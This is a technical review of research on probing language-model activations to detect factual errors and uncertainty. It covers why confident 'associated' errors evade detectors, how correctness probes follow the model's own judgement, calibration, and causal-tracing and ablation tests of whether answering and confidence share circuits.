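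Cheang and colleagues built 12,293 unfinished sentences from the database Wikidata, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, always taking the most probable answer. According to Geva and colleagues, when a model recalls a fact, attention carries information about the subject to the last token of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues blocked that route and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

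An error counted as "associated" if its shift was above the average shift for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The team then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. They trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs for Llama. The last row comes from a separate test with 200 answers of each kind.

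| What the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activation at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every detector did much worse on associated errors than on unassociated ones. The answer's probability and the subject's page views detected associated errors no better than guessing. The probe at the last token did best, but its score of 0.69 is too low for a reliable warning. For Mistral, the same probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

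The activations themselves showed the same pattern. In layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity between last-token activations was about 0.2 among correct answers, about 0.2 among associated errors, and about 0.5 among unassociated errors, where 1 means that two vectors have the same direction. Cheang and colleagues attribute the higher similarity to the wording of the prompt, which gives the activations shared features that remain when little information arrives from the subject.

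They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. The team acknowledges that some of this similarity between correct answers and associated errors is inevitable, because they sorted errors by attention to the subject. They therefore also corrupted the activations at the subject and at the last token, which they had not used for sorting. Both changes affected correct answers and associated errors strongly, and unassociated errors much less.

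#### How the threshold shapes the categories

The threshold applies only to errors, so the groups are not matched on shift size. Every associated error has a larger shift than the average correct answer, while the correct answers fall on both sides of that average. Suppose half the correct answers fall below the average and the other half have the same distribution of shifts as the associated errors. A detector that measured only shift size would then rank every associated error above the lower half of the correct answers and do no better than chance against the upper half. Its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

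A probe could therefore reach 0.69 by detecting the model's unusually heavy reliance on the subject, without any information about whether the answer is true. It is unclear whether Cheang and colleagues' probe did this, but comparing errors with correct answers that had shifts of the same size would settle it.

The threshold also raises the probe's score on unassociated errors, because it removes from that group the errors that most resemble correct answers. The shift varies continuously, so a higher threshold would move the mildest associated errors into the unassociated group and probably lower the 0.93. The gap between 0.93 and 0.69 is good evidence that some errors are much harder to detect than others, but its exact size depends on the threshold the team chose.

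A large shift also doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the particular person. A model asked for the father of someone with a Russian surname could guess a common Russian name. Blocking attention to the subject would disrupt that guess too, so the guess could count as an associated error even if the person never appeared in the training data.

#### How the mix of errors sets the headline score

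Most studies report a single AUROC for all errors together, which depends on the mix of errors in the test. AUROC is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher, so for a fixed set of scores, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by the number of errors of that kind.

Cheang and colleagues' AUROCs were 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated errors. On a test with 30 unassociated and 10 associated errors, the overall AUROC would be 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0.69 = 0.87. With 10 unassociated and 30 associated errors, it would be 0.25 × 0.93 + 0.75 × 0.69 = 0.75. The score falls by 12 points although the detector is as good at detecting each kind of error as before.

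This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from separate probes, each trained on one kind of error. A single probe would have to handle both. When Cheang and colleagues trained a probe on a mixture of both kinds, the AUROC for unassociated errors dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

#### Famous subjects and training to refuse

The mix of errors depends on how well known the subject is. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their questions into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors about obscure people and 29% of those about famous ones. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a test that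 includes many obscure people will overstate the share of errors a probe would catch in practice.

The team also tried training Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong. The table shows how often it refused after training on each kind of error. Both training sets also included correct answers for the model to keep.

| Errors used in training | Refused: unassociated errors | Refused: associated errors | Refused: correct answers |
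|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | not stated |

After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused associated errors no more often than questions it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate only to 33%. This suggests that the difficulty extends beyond linear probes, since the training adjusted attention and MLP modules throughout the model. But the training used only 1,000 errors and a single pass through the data, so more extensive training might work better.

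#### Setting the strength of the association directly

Researchers can avoid having to choose a threshold by controlling the associations in an experiment. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained small language models on descriptions of some of these people and kept others for testing. With probability ρ, a person's attribute was the one assigned to their surname, and otherwise it was random, so ρ set how strongly surnames predicted the other facts.

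As ρ increased, the models' errors became harder to detect with a linear probe, output probabilities or attention. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. Stronger associations also made training to refuse less effective, and larger models, up to 1 billion parameters, did no better. Because the researchers changed only ρ, these results are the clearest evidence that strong associations cause the difficulty.

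A similar trend appeared with real questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Overlap here means how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Where overlap was greatest, most detectors, including linear probes on GPT-OSS-20B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, did barely better than chance. This evidence is weaker, because questions with a lot of overlap may differ from the others in many other ways.

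### Answers that the model endorses

Cheang and colleagues defined confident errors by what happens inside the model, whereas Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, defined them by asking the model about its own answer. Lu tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on the Movies questions from Orgad and colleagues, which are about which actor played a given role.

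Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and asked the model about each, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu kept the pair only if the model's probability of "yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer, which produced four groups.

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
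|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Groups B and C are the informative ones because the model's judgement is wrong in both. A direction that tracks correctness should give right answers that the model rejects (B) higher scores than wrong answers that it endorses (C), while a direction that tracks the model's judgement should give them lower scores.

#### How a correctness probe can learn endorsement

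A made-up example shows how a probe trained only on correctness can follow whether the model endorses an answer. Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. The second is 2 for answers the model endorses and −2 for answers it rejects. Of 100 answers, 45 are right and endorsed, 5 right and rejected, 5 wrong and endorsed, and 45 wrong and rejected.

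The average activation is (1, 1.6) for right answers and (−1, −1.6) for wrong ones, so the difference-of-means direction is (2, 3.2). Each activation's score is its dot product with this direction.

| Answer | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, endorsed | 45 | 8.4 |
| Wrong, endorsed | 5 | 4.4 |
| Right, rejected | 5 | −4.4 |
| Wrong, rejected | 45 | −8.4 |

The probe's AUROC for correctness is 0.99, yet it scores every wrong answer the model endorses above every right answer the model rejects. A high AUROC on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show how the probe behaves when the model misjudges an answer.

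#### Separating the two directions

Lu used the average activation of each group, μ, at the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief. Two directions separate judgement from correctness:

w_judgement = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

w_correctness = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The first difference is between endorsed and rejected answers with correctness held fixed, and the second is between right and wrong answers with endorsement held fixed. Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the difference between endorsed right answers and rejected wrong ones. A probe learns this summed difference from ordinary data, in which the model's judgement is usually accurate.

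Lu learned the directions from one set of questions and tested them on groups B and C from the other. The table gives AUROCs averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the way up each model. In the "correctness labels only" column, the direction is an ordinary difference of means between right and wrong answers, and the score is how often it ranked an endorsed wrong answer above a rejected right one. A direction that tracked correctness would score below 0.5 there.

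| Model | Learned on → tested on | Correctness labels only: C above B | w_judgement: predicts endorsement | w_correctness: predicts correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths → Movies | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| | Movies → Maths | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths → Movies | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| | Movies → Maths | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Maths → Movies | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
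| | Movies → Maths | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Maths → Movies | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| | Movies → Maths | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

In all eight tests, the direction learned from correctness labels alone followed the model's judgement when judgement and correctness conflicted. The judgement direction transferred in every test and the correctness direction scored below chance, although its result for OLMo from Movies to Maths was within sampling error.

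The directions gave similar results on MMLU and on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.82 for judgement and 0.21 to 0.49 for correctness. The judgement direction still scored higher in all 16 tests that replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters X and Y and swapped their meanings, so the models' tendency to say "yes" does not explain the results. Neither the probability nor the length of the answers explained the results for Maths and Movies.

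Even on new questions from the same set, where transfer was not an issue, Lu's correctness direction beat chance only for Llama on mathematics. Its AUROC there was 0.69, slightly better than the judgement direction's 0.65. The judgement direction still worked in all eight cases, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.92.

#### What the selection leaves out

The answers Lu kept are far from typical. For Qwen2.5 7B, only 912 of 17,856 Movies records led to a usable pair. Lu required at least one right answer in eight attempts, so the endorsed errors that remain are ones the model sometimes avoids. That requirement removed every question the model got wrong all eight times, which is where its firmest misconceptions would be.

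The models' judgements were also often poor. Llama rejected 67% of its right answers on Movies, and Qwen2.5 7B accepted 75% of its wrong answers on mathematics. A "no" from Llama may therefore reflect a general tendency to reject its answers more than uncertainty about a particular actor. Lu notes that these judgements may draw on familiarity, fluency or a habitual way of responding.

Testing only on conflicts also creates a handicap much like the one in Ashuach and colleagues' test on questions where two models disagree. The model's judgement is always wrong in groups B and C, so any signal that contributes to that judgement will tend to point the wrong way there, even if it predicts correctness well in general. A probe can therefore score below 0.5 on the conflicts and still be useful. For example, the made-up probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would score 0 on them.

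Lu's analysis of all four groups compares answers to the same question and estimates how much correctness and endorsement each contribute to a direction's score. For the transferred correctness direction, the score rose with correctness, but endorsement had a larger effect in every test. The coefficients were 0.10 to 0.23 for correctness and 0.35 to 0.69 for endorsement.

The activations may still contain information about truth when these directions fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that if a truth probe's training examples didn't separate truth from some other property, the probe can fail even though another linear probe could still read the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence that truth and plausibility can have separate directions. A probe that distinguished falsehoods people believed in a past era from other falsehoods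 was nearly perpendicular to the paper's truth probe.

### Detecting truth and measuring uncertainty

The meaning of these results depends on whether the probe is interpreted as a truth detector or an uncertainty signal. A truth detector should give low scores to false answers, even those the model has every reason to accept, whereas an uncertainty signal should give low scores to answers the model has reason to doubt. If a model's training data consistently gave the wrong birth year for a composer, a probe that showed high confidence in that year would be failing as a truth detector but working as expected as an uncertainty signal.

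A mathematical model in Wang and colleagues' paper makes the difference precise. In one part of the data, a surface feature predicts a label of +1 or −1 correctly 99% of the time. The best possible estimate of the label's average value there is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98

Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a type of regression that fits its training data perfectly and still generalises well will give a value close to 0.98 (or −0.98) even for new cases in that region. Flagging low-confidence answers then misses the 1% that are wrong. They present this as a failure of confidence-based detection, and it is one if the aim is to catch every error. But the estimate is an almost perfect measure of uncertainty, because answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

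Lu's findings are also consistent with the probes measuring uncertainty. A model's confidence should affect whether it endorses its own answer, so a good confidence probe should predict that endorsement. The results are strong evidence against calling these probes truth detectors, but much weaker evidence against saying they measure the model's confidence. They don't show whether the probes measure an estimate of correctness or something cruder, such as commitment to an answer the model has already written.

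*Believe It or Not* (2025) tests the same distinction by training models on false facts and then applying truth probes. On multiple-choice questions, the probes tended to score the planted falsehoods as true, as they would if they followed what the model had learned. But they also gave those falsehoods high scores in the original model, before the training, so they may have worked poorly on this question format.

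#### Signs of something beyond confidence

Some studies suggest that activations can distinguish right from wrong answers even when the model is confident in both. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options. With confident right answers as the baseline, it looked for one set of features that were more active in confident wrong answers and another set that were more active in uncertain right answers.

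They found 700 features linked only to uncertainty, 255 linked only to wrong answers and 102 linked to both. If uncertainty and error were the same signal, the second group would be empty. But the grouping depends heavily on how the questions are split. The team had compared only the most and least certain quarters of the questions. When they split all the questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of the features linked solely to wrong answers stayed in that group, and most of the rest became linked to uncertainty too.

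Training on confident errors also helps a probe detect them. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors on questions that a model had answered correctly in all six earlier attempts. Asked for Greenland's national animal, for example, Llama 3.1 8B normally answered "polar bear" but switched to "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful. Linear probes trained on such errors under one kind of prompt worked almost as well under others, with a difference of less than 5%. Probes designed for confident errors did 1% to 5% better than general methods of reducing those errors.

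This result is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' findings. When a model has learned the right answer but gives another, its activations may contain traces of both, which a probe can use. If the model has learned only the misconception, there is no right answer to conflict with the wrong one. Armstrong and colleagues' direction did succeed on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but they had fitted it to questions from the same dataset.

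### What this means for calibration

Even if a sound measure of uncertainty can assign high confidence to a misconception, its scores still have to match how often the answers are right. Suppose a probe could not distinguish Llama's 3,506 correct answers from its 1,406 associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' data, and gave them all the same score. The calibrated score would be 3,506 / (3,506 + 1,406), or about 0.71. A probe that gave them all 0.95 would be badly overconfident, even if the errors were genuine misconceptions.

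That calibrated score also depends on the questions. On a set with equal numbers of correct answers and associated errors, a score of 0.71 would be too high by 0.21. A probe calibrated on ordinary trivia can be overconfident on questions that attract misconceptions, even if it reads the same signal from the model.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that a true-or-false probe can assign high confidence to statements about subjects the model has learned nothing about. The model has no misconception to be confident about in these cases, so the high scores are a fault in the probe, even if the probe is only meant to measure the model's uncertainty.

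### Whether familiarity would be enough

The model's familiarity with the subject could account for much of what Cheang and colleagues found. Page views alone separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probe's 0.93. Page views only roughly track how much a model has learned about someone, so a better measure of familiarity might come closer to the probe's score. And a probe that detected only familiarity would fail on associated errors, because these mostly concern the same well-known people as the correct answers.

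Familiarity cannot explain Lu's results in the same way, because both answers in each pair respond to the same question, so the film and the role are equally familiar in both. Lu also recalculated the directions from the differences between the two answers in each pair, which cancels any fixed contribution from the question. The judgement direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all eight tests.

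A probe that reads activations at the answer could detect how familiar that answer is to the model. For example, a model may endorse a famous actor's name more readily than an obscure one, regardless of who played the part. Lu's adjustment for the probability of the answer's tokens removes some of this effect but probably not all of it, because a famous name can be familiar to the model without being a likely answer to the question.

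A more direct test of question-only probes would use several questions about one person, such as a politician whose birth date the model can recall but whose mother's name it can't. Familiarity with the politician is the same for both questions. Comparing results across many people within each question type would also rule out a probe that only separates easy types from hard ones.

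## Whether answering and confidence depend on the same parts of the model

A probe's score doesn't show which parts of the model produce the signal it reads. Teplica and colleagues disturbed parts of a model and found that its answers and the probe's predictions usually changed together. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model's uncertainty comes from the process that recalls the fact, but several other signals would probably pass the same tests.

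### Shared or separate circuits

Teplica and colleagues hypothesise that the circuit that answers a question, meaning the set of components that together produce the answer, also produces the information about uncertainty. They call this "uncertainty introspection". If they are right, a low score from the probe means that recall itself went badly, perhaps because attention retrieved no birthplace from the vector for a person's name.

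Alternatively, separate circuits may handle uncertainty. They might refine a rough signal from the answering process or use other information, such as how well known the subject is. Damaging these circuits should change the probe's output but not the answers. If the circuits are shared, damaging any component should affect both the answers and the probe's output, or neither.

The probes were moderately accurate. On TriviaQA, their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.78 across the eight models, and on ARC's school science questions, from 0.50 to 0.70. The lowest figure was for Llama 2 13B on the ARC questions taken from an exam called Mercury, where balanced accuracy was 0.501, almost exactly chance.

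### Causal tracing

The first experiment used questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. It tracked m, the probability the model gives to the first token of the correct answer, and p, the output of the probe trained on TriviaQA. Causal tracing requires three kinds of run.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the question normally, and the researchers store its activations.
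2. In the corrupted run, they replace the input vectors for the subject's name with zeros, so the model has no information about whom the question concerns.
3. In a restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the clean activation at one layer and one token. They do this for each location in turn.

If restoring a location brings m back up, that location holds information the model needs for the answer. The same reasoning applies to p and the confidence estimate. Teplica and colleagues predicted that the two would recover in proportion:

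(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose m is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, while p is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.30 in the corrupted run. Restoring one location brings p to 0.60, which is halfway back. The formula predicts that m also recovers halfway, to 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.425. If m is actually 0.50, the prediction is too low by 0.075.

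The team scored these predictions by R², the share of the variation in m across locations that they explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse. They tried 100 questions on each model and kept those where the clean value of m was above 0.05, which left 414 of the 800 pairs of model and question. R² was above 0.6 in most of them. For each pair, the team also shuffled the results among locations 1,000 times to see how well the formula would do by chance. The real R² was significantly higher than the shuffled values (p < 0.05) in 403 pairs.

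The important locations fell into two clusters, one at the subject's tokens in earlier layers and one at the last token in later layers. These correspond to the enrichment and extraction steps in Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall.

The probability of the correct answer and the probe's output did not always move together. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" lowered the probability of the correct answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run, but raised the probe's output. This was common when the answer appeared in the question, possibly because the model suppresses copying words from its prompt. Information about the answer and about uncertainty also often reached the last token through attention in different layers. Teplica and colleagues consider these differences small enough to suggest that the probe uses the answering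 circuit directly, but the differences are also some evidence that the two kinds of information travel separately.

### Removing layers

Causal tracing examines one question at a time. To test whole datasets, the team removed one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with zeros, a method called zero-ablation. They predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's average output changed:

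m_clean − m_ablated = |p_ablated − p_clean|

Here m is the model's accuracy on complete sampled answers. If accuracy starts at 0.60 and the probe's average output moves from 0.62 to 0.40, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.38. The formula uses only the size of the probe's change because severe damage can raise the probe's output but rarely improves the answers.

The prediction was more accurate than with shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The paper's text gives a median R² of 0.33, but the 38 values in its appendix have a median of about 0.52. Six of those values are negative, all on WebQuestions or MMLU. The lowest is −0.81, for Llama 2 13B Chat on WebQuestions. There the prediction was less accurate than guessing the average, but it was still more accurate than with shuffled layers (p < 0.0001).

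Removing a single layer often has little effect on larger models, so the team also removed random subsets of layers. In each of 2,000 trials, every attention or MLP layer had a 20% chance of being removed. The team then used two linear regressions to estimate how much each layer contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of estimates agreed better than chance in 31 of 32 combinations.

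The table gives the results for TriviaQA. The last column is the R² between the two sets of estimates.

| Model | Probe's balanced accuracy | One layer removed (R²) | Random subsets removed (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
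| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The random-subset results are almost always statistically significant, but the agreement is modest. Across all 32 combinations, the median R² is 0.20 and the highest is 0.53. Noise may account for part of the modest agreement, since the regressions for accuracy explained only 7% to 22% of its variation in all but one case.

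In an appendix, Teplica and colleagues repeat the single-layer test on arithmetic with two-, three- and four-digit numbers in four models. The prediction beat shuffled layers in 11 of 12 cases, with R² values from −0.70 to 0.84. They suggest that models may behave similarly on some tasks other than recall. The result could also mean that the test responds to something much more general than fact retrieval.

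### How much agreement the method guarantees

The probe reads the last layer's output at the end of the question, and the model computes its first answer token from that same vector. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out this calculation in a survey of uncertainty measures. The model turns the final sum in the residual stream, h, into token probabilities:

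probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm rescales h, W holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The probe's output is σ(w · h + b). The first answer token and the confidence estimate therefore both depend on weighted sums of the same vector. An intervention can affect either one only by changing h, and a drastic change to h will usually affect both.

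Some causal-tracing results are known in advance. Restoring the last layer's full output at the last token returns m and p exactly to their clean values, whatever the probe measures. Restoring a token before the subject changes neither, because the model processes text from left to right, so the corruption never reached that token.

Locations like these can produce a high R² on their own. Suppose that both numbers stay at their corrupted values at 250 of 300 locations and return to their clean values at 30. At the other 20, m and p recover by independent amounts, each spread evenly between none and all. The formula's expected R² would still be about 0.89. A stricter analysis would exclude the locations where both numbers predictably recover fully or not at all, and report R² for the rest.

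Teplica and colleagues do not discuss this overlap. The overlap is a smaller problem for the single-layer test because m covers complete answers there, and the model computes the later tokens of an answer from other vectors.

A high R² in the single-layer test, which checks whether knowledge and confidence share circuits, can't show that the shared signal is confidence. For Llama 2 13B on the Mercury questions, the R² was 0.84, the second highest of all 38, even though the probe's balanced accuracy was at chance. Balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, so the probe may still have ranked the questions slightly better than chance, but it barely detected what the model knows.

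### Familiarity and the excluded errors

A probe that detected only familiarity, meaning how much the model had learned about a subject, would probably pass the causal-tracing test too. Zeroing the name "Terence Blanchard" removes the information the model needs to recognise the musician and to recall his instrument. Putting back the name's activations restores that information, so the probe's output would recover at much the same locations as the answer.

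*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a case study in which the mechanism for judging whether a model knows an entity seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Both processes would carry information from the subject's tokens to the end of the question, so causal tracing could easily make them look like one circuit. Teplica and colleagues do not test for familiarity.

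The team explains that it excluded questions with a clean m of 0.05 or less because there is nothing to recover if the model gives the right answer almost no probability. But the exclusion removed nearly half of the pairs, including confident errors, which are the best cases for separating correctness from endorsement. One of these errors was the model's answer to the question about Blanchard's instrument. The team suggests that in some cases like this, the probe may be following the path of the model's wrong answer. That fits the findings of Cheang and colleagues and of Lu that probes tend to give high scores to errors the model is committed to.

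### Damage that affects everything

Removing a layer can also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the question. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing an early or late MLP layer sometimes severely damages a model's ability to write coherent language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that zeroing is a poor choice because a component's output is seldom zero in normal use, so later layers receive input unlike anything they handled in training. A drop in accuracy may then reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the component's importance.

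A useful control is to check whether unrelated tasks also appear to share components. Li and Subramani (2026) did this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each task, they identified the most important attention heads and MLP layers (the task's circuit), removed them, and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on the others. With one method of choosing components, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points.

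The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. If addition and science questions share this many components, finding that recall and confidence depend on the same layers is weak evidence about how the two are related. Teplica and colleagues removed whole attention layers, which are larger units than the single heads in this study.

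Li and Subramani got a different result when they removed smaller units, individual neurons within the MLP layers. Performance on a task fell 27 to 29 points more when they removed that task's own circuit than when they removed another task's. But different examples of the same task relied on mostly different neurons, so these circuits describe the task as a whole less well.

#### A weak comparison

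The statistical tests have a similar limitation. Their null hypothesis is that the layers are interchangeable, so shuffling them would make no difference. A test can easily reject this hypothesis when two quantities share no mechanism, just because the first few layers matter a great deal to both, as they do to almost everything a model does. Teplica and colleagues shuffled attention and MLP layers separately to rule out the explanation that one type simply matters more, and they describe their formal test of the causal-tracing hypothesis as "somewhat weak".

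Shuffling also treats neighbouring layers as independent, but restoring layer 14 at a given token usually has nearly the same effect as restoring layer 15. The tests therefore have fewer independent data points than they seem to, so the p-values are too small.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using networks with random weights as a baseline, because many methods for explaining neural networks produce plausible results even on them. That baseline would not work here, since a random network can't answer trivia questions. The closest equivalent would be to leave the model intact and replace the confidence probe with random weights, or with a probe for something irrelevant, such as whether the subject's name is long. If p recovered just as well with those probes, the original result would not be evidence of anything specific to confidence.

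### Telling a shared location from a shared mechanism

Components that change the probe's output without changing the answer would best distinguish the two hypotheses. If a separate circuit refines a signal from the answering process, it would fail whenever that process failed, so damaging the answering components can't show whether the circuit exists. Researchers would have to damage the circuit itself to show that.

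Teplica and colleagues report that interventions generally affected the probe more than the model's answers. A separate circuit for confidence would produce this result, but so would a single shared circuit if the answers were more robust. Their tests could also miss a separate circuit if the model had a backup for it. They acknowledge a related problem with causal tracing, since restoring any one path may have little effect when information travels along several.

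A more direct test would keep one circuit and disable the rest of the model. Hanna and colleagues use this to check whether the circuit for one language task can perform another. Circuits for different grammatical tasks overlapped little, but they performed other grammatical tasks better than tasks such as reasoning. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also found that how much circuits overlap doesn't always match how well they perform each other's tasks. For confidence, researchers could keep only the components needed to produce the right answers and see whether the probe still separates known questions from unknown ones. If it doesn't, confidence also depends on other components.

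Swapping subjects could help test whether a probe detects knowledge of a fact or only familiarity with its subject. Suppose a model knows where one politician was born but not where another, equally familiar, was born. Researchers could ask where the first was born and replace the activations at that politician's name with those from the second's name. The probe's estimate should fall if it detects knowledge of the birthplace, but not if it detects only familiarity.

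Two signals can also occur at the same location in a model and still be largely independent. In multiple-choice tests of Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) trained probes on activations at the last token before the answer. The probes explained 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. Most of the information in the activations about one measure could not be predicted from the other measure.

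### Confidence formed after the answer

Later work on stated confidence points to a partly separate process. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question along with its own earlier answer and asked how confident it was. They altered activations at the last token before the answer, where Teplica and colleagues placed their probe, and at the line break just after the answer.

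Changes before the answer had no detectable effect on the stated confidence, but the same kinds of change at the line break had a large effect. Linear probes explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence at the position before the answer and about 75% at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model generates its answer and evaluates it in distinct computations.

This is good evidence that stated confidence doesn't just repeat the signal that selected the answer. But it doesn't refute the shared-circuits hypothesis. Teplica and colleagues studied an estimate made from the question alone, which is a different quantity from stated confidence. A model also applies the same layers at every token, so computations at different positions can use the same components.

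Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make stated confidence too high. They gave two models of about 3 billion parameters questions with the models' own wrong answers, then replaced those answers with the right ones and traced which connections between components accounted for the change in confidence. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

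The circuit's small size doesn't show that it is separate from answering. The answer was already in the prompt, so the experiment could not show whether the same components help produce answers. In the Qwen model, most of the important components were MLP layers, a type of component that Li and Subramani found in the circuits for every task.

### Features for uncertainty and features for error

Patel and colleagues worked with much smaller units, sparse-autoencoder features. They sorted the features into those linked only to uncertainty, only to wrong answers, or to both, then suppressed some of each kind and measured the effect on the models' answers to MMLU questions.

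The features linked only to uncertainty also affected answering. Suppressing one of them in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. This broadly supports the idea that uncertainty and answering share components, although any large change in the last layer acts almost directly on the output.

Features linked to both uncertainty and error behaved differently. The team used half of the questions to select those features whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy, then suppressed the selected features together on the other half. As a control, they applied the same selection to random features.

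| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| | random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| | linked to both | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| | random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| | linked to both | 67.85% | 0.278 |

In Llama, entropy fell by 75% while accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, so a model's expressed uncertainty can change greatly with little change in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with Teplica and colleagues' interpretation of their ablations, that a component contributes to uncertainty only if it can also contribute information about the answer. However, their probe estimates the chance of a correct answer, while entropy measures how spread out the output probabilities are. Multiplying the scores of all four options by the same number greater than 1 lowers entropy without changing which option comes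 first. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that adjust output entropy, and some of the suppressed features could have a similar role.

The features linked to both seem to supply much of the doubt that Llama ought to express, so Patel and colleagues seem too harsh in calling them "detrimental to output quality". Without these features, Llama's entropy is about 0.21, which corresponds to a probability of 96% for one option with the rest split evenly. The model is then close to certain on most questions but still gets 37% of them wrong. Three of the features, from one layer, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 for the entropy of the model's output.

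#### Whether error has its own features

The case for a separate error signal is weak. It rests on the features linked only to wrong answers, and of the 137 tested in Llama, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy when suppressed. As a group, the 137 features also predicted correctness barely better than chance.

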